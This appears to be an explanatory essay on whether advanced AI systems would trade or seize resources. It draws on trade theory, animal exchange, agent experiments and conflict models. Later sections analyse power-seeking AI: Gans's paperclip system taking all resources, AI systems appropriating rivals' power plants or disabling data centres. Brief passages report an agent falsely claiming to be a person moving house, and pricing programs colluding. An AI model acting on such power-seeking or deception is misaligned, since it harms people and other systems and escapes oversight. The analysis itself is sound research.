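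If A mostly wants chips, B mostly wants energy, and copying has given them the same production costs, their different goals give them little reason to trade, because each can make more of what it wants. Different goals do create gains from trade when the goods already exist and nobody can easily make more, as with a stock of rare metal or a good site for a dam. If A values a ton of the metal at 3 units of energy and B values it at 1, B can sell its metal to A for 2 units per ton, and both gain. The copies in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment had fixed stocks and different values, so they could gain from trade in this way.

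Even perfectly rational systems could have reason to trade goods, as when B can buy a chip for less than it would cost to make one. A classic theorem says that rational agents who begin with the same beliefs should not trade on private information, because the buyer should treat an offer to sell as a warning, but this applies to bets on what something is worth. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) starts from that theorem and finds that agents with slightly different computing power settle into not trading, while agents with identical power may, in some games, never settle at all. The paper describes this failure to settle as akin to trade, which is a stretch.

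Systems with the same costs and goals could still insure each other. Suppose two systems each need 4 units of energy a month to keep running, and each gets 10 in a good month and 2 in a bad one, with both equally likely. Alone, each falls short in half of all months. If they agree that a system with a surplus will help one that is short, they fall short only when both have a bad month, which happens a quarter of the time if their luck is independent. Their luck may be close to independent if bad months come from low rainfall at distant dams, but not if they come from faults in software that one system copied from the other.

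Finally, even identical systems could gain by dividing up work that takes a lot of resources to set up. Suppose A and B each have 100 hours of factory time a month and need two kinds of chip in equal numbers. A production line for either kind takes 30 hours to set up, and then each chip takes one hour. Alone, a system has to set up both lines and can make only 20 chips of each kind. If each system sets up a different line, it can make 70 chips and swap half of them, so both end up with 35 of each kind.

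*Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade* (Krugman, 1980) models two countries with identical tastes, technology and resources. Both gain from trade because each product has a fixed cost that only one country needs to pay, and it doesn't matter which country makes which product. *Intraindustry Specialization and the Gains from Trade* (Krugman, 1981) adds that as countries become more similar, they increasingly trade different versions of the same kind of product. If copying makes AI systems similar, they might likewise trade one kind of chip for another rather than chips for energy.

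Economies of scale give AI systems a reason to trade only if copying doesn't remove the set-up cost. Training a model is very expensive, but others who can copy the finished model don't have to pay for the training again. A and B could also avoid paying for the second production line by merging, so economies of scale don't necessarily favour trade.

Trade may also make identical producers different. In Moro and Norman's *Endogenous Comparative Advantage*, countries that start out the same can develop different skills once they trade, and staying the same may be unstable. A little evidence suggests that AI agents also benefit from specialising. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents won control of a task through auctions. When the researchers added an agent that could use all four available tools to a set of financial questions, the specialists still won frequently. *Economy of Minds* attributes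 this to the generalist's instructions, which had to cover everything and became broad and cautious. That explanation assumes a limit on how much the instructions could hold, which might not constrain a much larger system.

### A model in which the gains have to double

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about trade. In their model, two agents are in equilibrium when neither can do better by changing only its own spending. Neither agent buys anything from the other in equilibrium unless each gets at least twice as much from a dollar spent on the other's products as from a dollar spent on its own.

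The model follows a fixed stock of money. Each agent chooses once and for all what fraction to spend on the other's products, and it spends the rest on producing for itself, so that this money comes back to it. The movement of the money has the mathematics of a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. If A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products and B spends a fraction q on A's, A's share of the money settles at q/(p + q). Suppose a dollar gives A a benefit of a when A spends it on itself and b when A spends it on B's products. A's long-run benefit per round is then

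q × [pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q).

Suppose a is 1 and b is 1.5, and B is in the same position as A. If both spend all their money on each other, each has half the money and gets 0.75. If A stops buying while B continues, A ends up with all the money and gets 1. So A stops, and B must stop too or end up with nothing. If they started with equal amounts of money, each now gets 0.5, less than when they traded.

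If b were 3, each would get 1.5 from trading, and A would lose if it stopped buying. The break-even point is 2, because an agent that stops buying doubles its money. Even when b is above 2, not trading remains an equilibrium, since an agent that buys from someone who never buys back eventually runs out of money.

The condition is so strong because of how the model treats money and spending. In the model, B keeps spending the same fraction on A's products after A has stopped buying. More importantly, an agent with twice as much money gets twice as much from producing for itself. Real money doesn't make a power plant generate more electricity, and if A hoarded dollars and never spent them, it would gain nothing from them.

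The condition would rule out trade in the chips and energy example. At a price of 2, A gets twice as much energy for a chip's worth of work as it could make itself, but B gets only 1.5 times as many chips as it could make, and no price gives both of them at least double. Yet both gain from trading, and in a direct swap A can't keep selling chips while refusing to take B's energy.

The title reflects a further result about two powerful agents and two weaker ones. If every buyer gets more for a dollar from either powerful agent than from either weaker one, the two groups never trade, so the powerful agents are of no use to the weaker ones. This assumption leaves out comparative advantage. B is worse than A at everything, but it can still sell energy to A by accepting a low enough price. Sellers in the model can't lower their prices. Cai and colleagues say they plan to add different kinds of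 products, and agents that care about the short term as well as the long term.

The model fits better if the agents pay with something in fixed supply that both need for production. If B paid A for chips with power plant sites, every purchase would leave A able to produce more and B less. B might then reasonably turn down chips even at a seemingly low price.

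## Whether exchange requires a human mind

AI systems would get none of these gains if they couldn't trade. Adam Smith thought that animals couldn't. He wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that nobody ever saw a dog make a "fair and deliberate exchange of one bone for another with another dog". He thought dogs lose a good deal by this. A strong mastiff gets no benefit from a greyhound's speed, because the two can't exchange what their talents produce.

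Smith was less sure why dogs don't trade. He suspected that the human habit of trading follows from reason and speech, but said the question was outside his subject. He pointed out that no animal signals to another which thing is its own, which is the other's, and that it is willing to swap them. To trade bones, a dog would have to recognise who holds which bone, compare the bones and make an offer. It would also need some confidence that the other dog wouldn't take both.

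Language models can already compare goods and make offers, so if reason and speech are enough for exchange, advanced AI systems should be able to trade. But some creatures and programs that have neither do a surprising amount of trading, or something close to it.

### Traders that bid at random

The most mindless traders that economists have tested are probably programs that pick their prices at random. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced people with such programs in a double auction, a market where buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when the highest bid meets the lowest ask. The programs had no strategy and learned nothing. Their only limit was a budget constraint, which stopped them from selling for less than their cost or buying for more than the good was worth to them. With that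 limit, they achieved close to 100% of the gains that a perfect allocation would have produced.

For example, suppose two sellers each own a chip. One values its chip at 2 units of energy and the other at 8. One buyer values a chip at 10 units and another at 4. The total gain is largest, at 8 units, if the only trade is between the buyer who values a chip at 10 and the seller who values it at 2. Now suppose that buyers and sellers meet in random pairs. The buyer bids a random amount between 0 and its value, the seller asks for a random amount between its value and 10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

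| Buyer's value | Seller's value | Chance of a deal when they meet | Gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 40% | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 10% | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 6% | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0% | none |

The best pair trades first about 71% of the time. If another pair trades first, the remaining buyer and seller eventually trade too, and the total gain is only 4. On average, the traders get 86% of the maximum gain. Without the budget constraint, both chips always end up with the buyers, and the traders get 50% of the maximum. A double auction improves on random meetings because only the highest bid and the lowest ask count, and this favours the buyers who value chips most and the sellers who value them least.

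Traders can also correct bad trades if they can resell. The buyer who values a chip at 4 can sell it to the seller who values one at 8 and has just given one up, which raises the total gain to 8. Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter proved more generally in 1975 that random traders who refuse losses eventually reach an efficient allocation if they can keep retrading and their trades affect nobody else.

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction owes its efficiency largely to its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. Critics have since objected that the budget constraint isn't part of that structure, because nothing in an ordinary market stops a buyer from overpaying. Buyers avoid overpaying because they know what the good is worth to them and don't want to pay more than that, so Gode and Sunder had in effect given their random traders a little self-interest. The critics also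 dispute Gode and Sunder's claim that prices in the simulations settle near the competitive level. In the example, the buyer whose limit is 10 might get the chip for 3 or for 9. Both prices are equally efficient, but the seller earns more at 9.

Another criticism comes from a replication in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, which found that the near-perfect results depended on an overlooked rule that cancelled all outstanding bids and asks after each trade. Every trader still in the market then drew a new price, so a buyer who had drawn an unluckily low bid got another chance. The results therefore depended on the auction's rules even more than Gode and Sunder had realised, and a slightly different auction might need cleverer traders.

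These objections are good, but they give little support to the view that exchange needs a human mind. They show that a trader must at least refuse bad deals, and a line of code can do that, given what each good is worth to the trader. A system that can reason and speak far better may still fail to refuse them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. Employees goaded it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, which the random programs could not have done.

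Some human behavior in markets may not require much of a mind either. In theory, a price ceiling above the competitive price shouldn't change anything, but in laboratory experiments it does. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) found that traders who bid and ask at random reproduce many, though not all, of the gaps between theory and experiment. The ceiling rules out the highest random asks, which lowers the average price even if nobody would have paid those asks.

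### Plants, fungi and monkeys

Gode and Sunder built the auction for their programs. In nature nobody builds one, but biologists have found something like a market there anyway.

In *Biological markets* (1994), Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein set out a theory of markets with two kinds of trader, each with something the other can use. If individuals can choose their partners, those on the same side have to compete by offering more. The terms of exchange should then depend on how many traders there are on each side, as in a human market. The traders don't have to understand any of this, because natural selection favours those that switch to better partners.

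Toby Kiers and colleagues tested how far partner choice extends in *Reciprocal Rewards Stabilize Cooperation in the Mycorrhizal Symbiosis* (2011). Mycorrhizal fungi live in and around plant roots. They supply the plant with phosphorus from the soil, and the plant supplies them with carbon as sugars. The researchers grew a relative of alfalfa with several species of fungus at once and gave the plant carbon dioxide containing a traceable form of carbon. More of this carbon reached the species that supplied more phosphorus.

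They then grew roots and fungi in divided dishes, which let them vary what each side had to offer. A root with access to two patches of the same fungus sent more carbon to the patch with more phosphorus, and a fungus with access to two roots sent more phosphorus to the root with more sugar. So both sides give less to a partner that offers less, even though neither has a nervous system.

Kiers and colleagues showed that the quantities of carbon and phosphorus that plants and fungi exchange respond to each other, but not that a plant gives a better partner more carbon per unit of phosphorus. If a root sends one fungus 10 units of carbon for 1 unit of phosphorus and another fungus 20 units for 2, it sends more carbon to the better partner at the same exchange rate. To show that the rate responds to supply, one would have to see it change when more suppliers arrive.

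Cécile Fruteau and colleagues saw such a change in wild vervet monkeys (*Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers in wild vervet monkeys*, 2009). In each of two groups, they arranged for one low-ranking female to be the only monkey that could give the others access to a container of food. The others began to groom her more, relative to the grooming she gave in return. When the researchers let a second female provide food too, the first one's advantage shrank. "Price" seems a fair word for the grooming the monkeys gave in exchange for access to food, since the rate fell when a competitor appeared.

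The rate at which plants and fungi exchange carbon and phosphorus can reasonably be called a "price", but neither side quotes it or can turn down an offer before the goods arrive. Exchange in the strict sense also requires each side to prefer what it gets, and a root has no preferences in any ordinary sense. A partner that gives more also doesn't always get more. In *Mycorrhizal Networks*, Florian Walder and colleagues (2012) report that flax grown with sorghum on a shared fungal network contributed little of the carbon but received up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network supplied.

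Monkeys can respond to prices. For *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to trade metal discs with people for food, and gave them a budget of discs to spend on different foods. When the researchers lowered the price of one food and adjusted the budget, the monkeys bought more of that food, as the standard theory of consumer choice predicts.

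The monkeys also made a mistake that people make. One experimenter held out one piece of apple and half the time added a second. Another held out two pieces and half the time took one back. Both gave 1.5 pieces on average, but the monkeys spent about 70% of their discs with the first experimenter. They apparently disliked losing a piece of apple more than they liked gaining one. So animals without language can respond sensibly to prices and can share some of the quirks people show in markets.

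But the capuchins had learned to trade with people, and the discs were useless to them for anything else. A harder test is whether an animal will give up food it could eat. In *Chimpanzee Autarky* (2008), Sarah Brosnan and colleagues found that their chimpanzees would hand a person a food they liked less to get one they liked much more, but usually kept what they had when the gain was small.

The researchers suggest that chimpanzees either have no norms of ownership, and so rarely get the chance to benefit from trade, or face such a high risk of being cheated that only a large gain justifies trading. An animal that expects to receive the other food four times out of five should refuse any swap that improves its meal by less than 25%. If either explanation is right, chimpanzees can compare foods well enough but lack confidence in the other party.

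### Learning to barter from nothing

Animals have millions of years of evolution behind them, and Gode and Sunder's programs could already make bids. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, tested whether artificial agents could learn to trade without being told what trade was. The agents lived in a simulated world called Fruit Market, where they could harvest, eat and swap apples and bananas. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually does more of whatever earned it a reward. The agents differed in what they could harvest and what they liked to eat, so they could gain from trade.

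Textbook traders already know that the other side has chickens and wants corn. The agents in Fruit Market didn't know what their own actions did, or even that the other agents were pursuing goals. They had to discover trade by chance, which required two agents to make suitable offers in the same step. If each of two neighbours happens to make a suitable offer in one step out of 100, both will do so in the same step only once in 10,000.

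Eating made it harder still, because an agent that has learned to eat fruit eats whatever it picks and has nothing left to experiment with. Johanson and colleagues trained 16 agents, each with its own neural network, and put 10 of them into each run of the world. Each agent had about 800 million steps of experience on average.

The agents learned to barter. When the researchers changed supply or demand, production, consumption and prices mostly moved as introductory economics would predict. For example, fruit was cheaper where it was plentiful. Some agents became merchants, buying fruit in one region and carrying it to another where it sold for more. If an apple costs half a banana in one region and two bananas in another, an agent can profit from trade without picking any fruit itself. None of the populations adopted a fruit as money.

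So trade can arise among learners that have never read about it. It took a good learning method, though, and an agent design only a few years older mostly got the worst possible score. Johanson and colleagues had also built part of trade into the environment, which carried out the exchange when two nearby agents made matching offers, so no agent risked giving up its apple without getting a banana.

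They also point out a difference from *The AI Economist*, the simulation of builders and gatherers, in which all the worker agents shared a single network. Once two of them had happened to trade, all of them could learn from it. Copies of an advanced AI system that share what they learn would have the same advantage.

### Language models that trade for people

Language models don't have to discover trade for themselves, because they learn from text in which people describe it at length. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee got $100 to spend. In December 2025, agents acting for the employees advertised and haggled on the company's messaging system with no human involvement. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees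 then handed over the goods in person.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one run, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in another, Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

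Telling an agent to bargain hard made much less difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more to begin with, and the effect was not statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for asking price. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and the others rated theirs at 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

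In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then tried to get them a book they would enjoy. Anthropic reran each of these markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the outcome of the negotiations more than the instructions did.

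The agents traded well, but they often didn't know what the employees they represented wanted. Anthropic had the employees rank 10 books and compared their rankings with those of their agents. The rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, which may be right, but random guessing would match on 22 or 23. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked this information.

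Together, the two projects suggest that bargaining skill mainly affects how much each side gets. If B were a weaker bargainer than A, it might pay 2.7 units of energy for a chip instead of 2 and still be better off than if it made its own. Like the employees with Haiku, it might also never find out that it could have gotten a better deal.

The projects are weaker evidence on whether exchange requires a human mind, because Claude learned from human writing and may have been imitating people when it traded. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person online. Random bidders and fruit-eating agents are much cruder, but they didn't copy anyone, so they are better evidence that trade doesn't depend on imitating people.

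### What the researchers supplied

One agent in Project Deal arguably bought something for itself. An employee had told it to spend up to $5 on a present for Claude, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. But a human had authorised the purchase and paid for it, and the balls are now in Anthropic's office. If the balls hadn't been delivered, the agent couldn't have done much about it, but the employee could have talked to the colleague who sold them.

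*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes this arrangement in terms from Thomas Hobbes. An agent acting within its authority binds the person who gave it that authority, so a person who delegates a purchase remains answerable for it. Nobody gave A and B their authority, so their promises bind only themselves, and a system that others can copy, retrain or switch off may be hard to hold to a promise.

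Anthropic had also promised the employees that they would actually exchange the goods, so none of the agents had to wonder whether the seller would turn up with the snowboard. Similarly, the auction completed every trade that Gode and Sunder's programs agreed on, and the capuchins dealt with experimenters who reliably handed over some food. In all these studies, the researchers made sure that the other side would deliver, which is the part of Smith's problem that seems to have stopped the chimpanzees.

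They usually also supplied a meeting place. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions as a fair way to divide resources among AI agents, and Gode and Sunder's results are a reason to expect good auctions to help even agents that bargain poorly. But somebody has to run an auction and exclude bidders who don't pay. A company or government could do that for agents with human owners, while A and B would have to do it themselves or agree on someone else to do it.

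Agents may be able to work out some other rules without help. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which groups of language models earned rewards for choosing the same name as their partner. Each group settled on a shared name with nobody in charge. AI systems might similarly settle on a common unit for prices or on standard terms of sale. Baronchelli is more worried than reassured, because a group can develop a strong preference that no member had individually, and pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without talking to one another.

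AI systems without owners might find trade easier in one respect, because they would trade on their own behalf and wouldn't have to guess at anyone else's tastes. The agents in Project Swap had to guess from a five-minute chat what somebody else would like to read. A system without an owner can measure how much electricity it can spare and how fast its chips are wearing out. It might still misjudge how useful a new kind of chip would be, but people misjudge their purchases too.

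Plants and fungi are the best evidence that trade can work without anyone to enforce it. They exchange carbon and phosphorus a little at a time, and either side can cut back when it gets less from the other. A and B could do the same. If B wants to sell 100 chips for 200 units of energy, it can send one chip, wait for 2 units, and then send the next. If A stops sending energy, B loses at most one chip. This works for goods that are easy to divide, such as chips and electricity, but not for something like a dam, which can't be handed over in small parts.

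Small instalments also protect B only from a partner that stops paying, and A has other ways to get chips, such as theft. Most of these experiments made theft impossible. Fruit Market's agents could swap fruit only when both had made an offer, and Claude, confined to a messaging system, couldn't take the snowboard. More recent simulations let agents attack each other or withhold goods as well as trade.

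*Monkey Business* (2005), by Stephen Dubner and Steven Levitt, describes how one capuchin picked up a whole tray of discs, threw it into the cage where the rest of the group lived and ran in after it. The researchers had to buy the discs back with food.

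## When taking pays better than trading

The capuchins gained from the theft. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer quotes Vilfredo Pareto's remark that people put their efforts into either producing goods or appropriating goods that others have produced. Appropriation means taking things or threatening to take them, and economists also include the effort others spend guarding against this.

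Whether A does better by taking B's energy than by buying it depends on what A has to give up to take it. In some economic models the taker gives up nothing, and in others each side has to give up production in order to arm.

### Strength in place of ownership

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) takes the textbook model of exchange and replaces ownership with strength. Nobody owns anything, and everyone knows how the agents rank in strength. A stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one holds, and taking uses up no resources. An allocation is a jungle equilibrium if no agent wants to take anything that a weaker agent holds.

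Such an equilibrium always exists. One results when the strongest agent chooses first, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Suppose there are three agents and three houses, and each agent can use only one.

| Agent | Order of preference | Gets in the jungle | Gets in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | lake, hill, town | lake | lake |
| Middle | lake, town, hill | town | hill |
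| Weakest | town, lake, hill | hill | town |

In the jungle, the strongest agent takes the lake house. The middle agent wants it too, but has to settle for the town house, and the weakest gets the hill house, which it likes least.

The market outcome depends on who owns what at the start. Suppose the weakest agent owns the lake house, the strongest owns the town house and the middle agent owns the hill house. The weakest and the strongest swap, and each gets its favourite. The middle agent would prefer either of their houses to its own, but neither would accept the hill house in exchange.

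Both outcomes are efficient in the economic sense that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the jungle, an agent can get something better only if a stronger agent gives up something it chose earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the result also holds for divisible goods, under standard assumptions about preferences.

They also describe a chief who owns all the houses and wants only gold, and merchants who each have a different amount of gold and want only a house. The richest merchant gets its first choice, the next richest chooses from the remaining houses, and so on. The merchants end up with the same houses they would have taken in a jungle where richer merchants were also stronger.

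In his concluding comments, Rubinstein calls the article a rhetorical exercise. When he lectures on it, he asks the audience to imagine an introductory economics course at the University of the Jungle. Teachers often praise markets for being efficient, and the lecturers there could praise robbery for the same reason. He isn't recommending the jungle. His point also applies to AI systems, since a proof that advanced systems would reach an efficient allocation wouldn't show that they would trade or respect anyone's property.

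The efficiency result is also less secure when agents have to produce the goods. Suppose the strongest system runs equally well on solar or hydroelectric power, while a weaker one can use only hydroelectric power. If the strongest takes the dam, the weaker system goes without power, even though the strongest could have used solar just as well. Piccione and Rubinstein avoid this problem in their own extension to production, but they think inefficiency is more common when goods must be produced.

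Another difficulty is that B has little reason to generate electricity if A will take it all. Human conquerors have usually had to leave their subjects enough to keep them alive and working. A might be able to seize B's power plant and run it with copies of itself. This is conjecture, but A would then have no need to keep B going, which would remove one of the main practical reasons for a conqueror to show restraint.

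### When the strongest always wants more

Weaker agents in the jungle get something only because Piccione and Rubinstein assume that each agent can consume a limited amount. Without this assumption, they say, "the strongest agent gets all the resources". Suppose three AI systems share 100 megawatts and none can use more than 40. The strongest takes 40, the next takes 40 and the weakest gets 20. If the strongest could use any amount, it would take all 100, and that outcome would also be efficient.

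Piccione and Rubinstein defend the assumption by pointing to the physical limits on what people can consume. They agree that people may want unlimited wealth, but think this is mostly a desire for influence or status, which needs a different kind of model. Their defence doesn't apply as easily to AI systems. Omohundro's chess robot could always use more computing power, and a system with spare electricity and chips could run more copies of itself.

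*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses the jungle model to study Bostrom's example of an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Gans ranks people by strength and adds one AI system. If the system is stronger than every person and can always make more paperclips with more resources, it takes all the resources.

A goal with a limit might not prevent this. Gans repeats Bostrom's argument that a system told to make exactly one million paperclips can't be certain it has counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to check. But the benefit of checking shrinks fast. If each recount halves the system's doubt, less than a millionth of the original doubt is left after 20 recounts. If taking resources had any noticeable downside for the system, it would soon stop. In the jungle taking has no downside, so even a millionth is reason enough to continue. A system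 with modest goals is therefore much less dangerous when others can resist or punish theft.

Gans then considers an AI system that starts with no strength and no resources, and has to spend resources to become stronger than each person in turn. Suppose there are ten people with 10 units each. Overtaking the weakest requires no units, overtaking the next requires 1, the one after that 2, and so on up to 9. Each step brings in 10 units and uses at most 9, so the system takes all 100 units and spends 45 of them. If each step required twice as many units, the system would stop after five people, because overtaking the sixth would use 10 units and bring in only 10.

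Gans goes on to argue that the paperclip system might choose to stay weak, although the argument so far supports those who expect an AI system to take everything. He assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by building other AI systems with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must build one whose goal is power. This specialist would become stronger than the paperclip system and take its resources too, because it would want power rather than paperclips. The paperclip system foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It can safely build research specialists, which don't seek power, and it gets its materials by trading.

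The argument depends on the first assumption. Gans says that the danger returns if a system can improve itself while keeping its original goals, and that his paper can't settle whether it could. He also considers whether the paperclip system could design a specialist that hands over whatever it seizes, but replies that the specialist might keep gathering power in case somebody needed it again. This is possible, although a system that can design a specialist in conquest might also be able to design one that stops when told.

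Gans's model also has only one AI system that could seek power. If both A and B could build a specialist in conquest, A would have to compare the risk that its own specialist turns on it with the risk that B builds one first. Gans also concludes that a paperclip system that only trades can't make people worse off. In Korinek's model, though, people lose their wages to machines that never take anything by force.

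### Between the jungle and the market

People who take things by force often want an excuse. *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle* (Rubinstein and Yıldız, 2021) adds this to the model by letting an agent use its strength to get something only if it can justify its claim by a criterion that everyone accepts. To justify the claim, the agent must rank first by that criterion among the current holder and everyone who would prefer the thing to what they have. In equilibrium, each agent is the strongest of those who can justify a claim to what it holds.

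Rubinstein and Yıldız use the same preferences as in the table of houses to show that such rules can make the jungle less orderly. We can call the accepted criteria seniority and need. The middle agent ranks first by seniority, followed by the strongest and then the weakest. The weakest ranks first by need, followed by the strongest and then the middle agent.

Suppose the agents begin with the jungle allocation. Everyone wants the lake house, and the strongest agent, who holds it, can't justify keeping it because it ranks only second by both criteria. The middle agent takes the lake house on grounds of seniority. The weakest could claim it on grounds of need, but the middle agent is stronger. The weakest then moves into the town house, its favourite, and the strongest gets the hill house. Now only the strongest and the middle agent want the lake house, and the strongest takes it back because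 its need is greater. The middle agent then takes the town house from the weakest on grounds of seniority, and everyone is back where they started. In fact, no allocation of the three houses is stable.

If the agents accept only one criterion, and it ranks them without ties, that criterion decides who gets what and strength makes no difference. If strength is one of the accepted criteria, the outcome is the same as in the ordinary jungle. A group of AI systems that wanted a stable division of resources might therefore do better with one clear rule than with several reasonable ones. But in this model even the strongest agent obeys the rules, and with real agents someone would have to enforce them.

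An agent can also take first and trade afterwards. In Houba and Luttens (2025), *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, a stronger agent, A, can seize some combinations of goods but not others, and then bargains with its victim, B. In a version of the paper's example, there are 4 chips and 4 units of energy. A can seize any bundle for which 4 times the chips plus 3 times the energy is no more than 16. A values a bundle at chips multiplied by energy, so it needs some of each. B values a bundle at the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, so it still benefits from having only one of the goods.

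If A could only take, it would take 2 chips and about 2.7 units of energy. If A can also make B a final offer, it does best to take just 1 chip and all 4 units of energy, leaving B with 3 chips and no energy. A then sells B 0.75 units of energy for 2.25 chips. A ends up with 3.25 of each good and B with 0.75 of each, which B values exactly as much as the 3 chips it had before the trade. If B could make the final offer instead, A would take 2 chips and about 2.7 units of energy, and have about 2.3 of each after trading.

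A strong agent that expects to trade may take whatever its victim would give the most to get back, even if the agent has less use for it. Houba and Luttens conclude that the jungle allocation is rarely the right starting point for the trade that follows. An observer who arrived after the seizure would see A and B trading chips for energy on terms both accept, and might mistake this for an ordinary market.

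### Guns and butter

In the jungle, the stronger agent always wins and never has to pay for its strength. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, review models that drop both of these assumptions. In the best-known one, each side divides its resources between arms and useful production, or guns and butter. The two sides then fight over everything that they have produced. Side 1 wins with probability

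p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m),

where G1 and G2 are the two sides' arms and m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. Economists call this function a conflict technology. A side with twice as many arms as its opponent wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 89% if m is 3.

Each side chooses the amount of arms that maximizes its expected income, given the other side's choice. If the two are equally rich and productive, each spends m/(m + 1) of its resources on arms. With 100 units each and m equal to 1, each spends 50. If each remaining unit makes one unit of output, they produce 100 units in total instead of the 200 they could produce without arms, and each expects to get 50.

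Neither side gains by arming more or less than this. An extra unit of arms would raise a side's chance of winning by about half a percentage point, which adds half a unit to its average winnings when the prize is 100. It would also shrink the prize by one unit, which lowers the side's average winnings by half a unit because it wins half the time.

The two would be much better off without arms, since each could then have 100 units. But if either had none, the other could win everything with a few weapons. The loss occurs even without fighting, because two sides that peacefully divide the output according to their chances of winning will arm just as much.

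Now suppose that A makes 4 units of output from each unit of resources and B makes only 1, while both make arms equally well. They still have 100 units of resources each. If property were secure, A would have 400 units of output and B 100. Without secure property, A puts about 42 units of resources into arms and B about 83. Together they produce 250 units, half as much as they would with secure property. A wins a third of the time, so it expects about 83 units, and B expects about 167.

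B arms more because it gives up less output to do so. A gives up 4 units of output for each unit of resources it puts into arms, while B gives up 1. B therefore has a comparative advantage in fighting. It also has a lot to gain by fighting, since A makes about 233 of the 250 units. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, kings and knights lived better than the people who fed them.

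Two equally productive sides would both welcome secure property. In the unequal case, B would oppose it because B expects 167 units without it and only 100 with it. A might pay B to keep the peace, if they could enforce the bargain.

In the model, A also gains little from becoming more productive. If A had been only as productive as B, each would have expected 50 units. Quadrupling A's productivity raises A's expected amount by 33 units and B's by 117.

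Something similar happens when one side is richer. Suppose the two are equally productive, but A has 120 units of resources and B has 80. Each puts 50 units into arms and expects to get 50, so A gains nothing from its extra wealth. Hirshleifer (1991) named this tendency in *The Paradox of Power*, arguing that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, found support for the idea in laboratory experiments with 279 people.

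### What might be different for AI systems

Changing the assumptions of the guns and butter model gives definite results, but which assumptions fit AI systems is conjecture. Even for human conflicts, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of a conflict technology in 2006.

The table starts from a case where A is four times as productive as B. All the figures are calculated from the model, with m equal to 1 unless otherwise noted.

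| Assumption | A's resources in arms | B's resources in arms | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property is secure | 0 | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| A is better at production only | 42 | 83 | 83 | 167 |
| B copies A's production methods | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| A is four times better at making arms too | 31 | 100 | 153 | 124 |
| A is better at both, and m is 4 | 38 | 100 | 209 | 38 |
| A is better at production only, but can destroy its output if it loses | 38 | 34 | 165 | 31 |

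The assumption that A is better only at production is probably the weakest when applied to AI systems. A system that is much better at designing chips and running factories would probably also be better at designing weapons and breaking into computers. If A is four times better at everything, it wins more often than B. But B, which puts everything into arms and produces nothing, still expects 124 units, more than it would have if property were secure.

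Without secure property, A's expected income more than doubles, from 83 to 200 units, if B copies its production methods, whereas with secure property A had good reason to keep them secret. Copying makes B's resources more useful in production, so B puts fewer of them into arms, and there is more output to win. A might even give its methods away, but it would have to choose them carefully, because a method for making better chips might also help B make better weapons.

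**Decisive attacks.** Hirshleifer found that the richer side widens its lead over the poorer one only if fighting is decisive enough. In the table, this happens when m rises to 4. A then expects more than five times as much as B, compared with four times as much under secure property. Attacks on software could be very decisive, because every copy of a program has the same flaws. If B finds a flaw in the software that runs all of A's data centres, it might disable them all in an afternoon. But A might find the flaw first, or run different software at each site.

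Hirshleifer's later paper, *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), concludes that a balance in which rivals both produce and fight can last only if fighting isn't too decisive and everyone has enough income to survive. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) finds that the balance can survive even very decisive fighting when the rivals are groups whose members would each rather leave the effort to others. A thousand copies of an AI system with a single shared goal wouldn't leave the effort to each other. They would be more like the single-minded fighters in Hirshleifer's model, whose balance is easier to upset.

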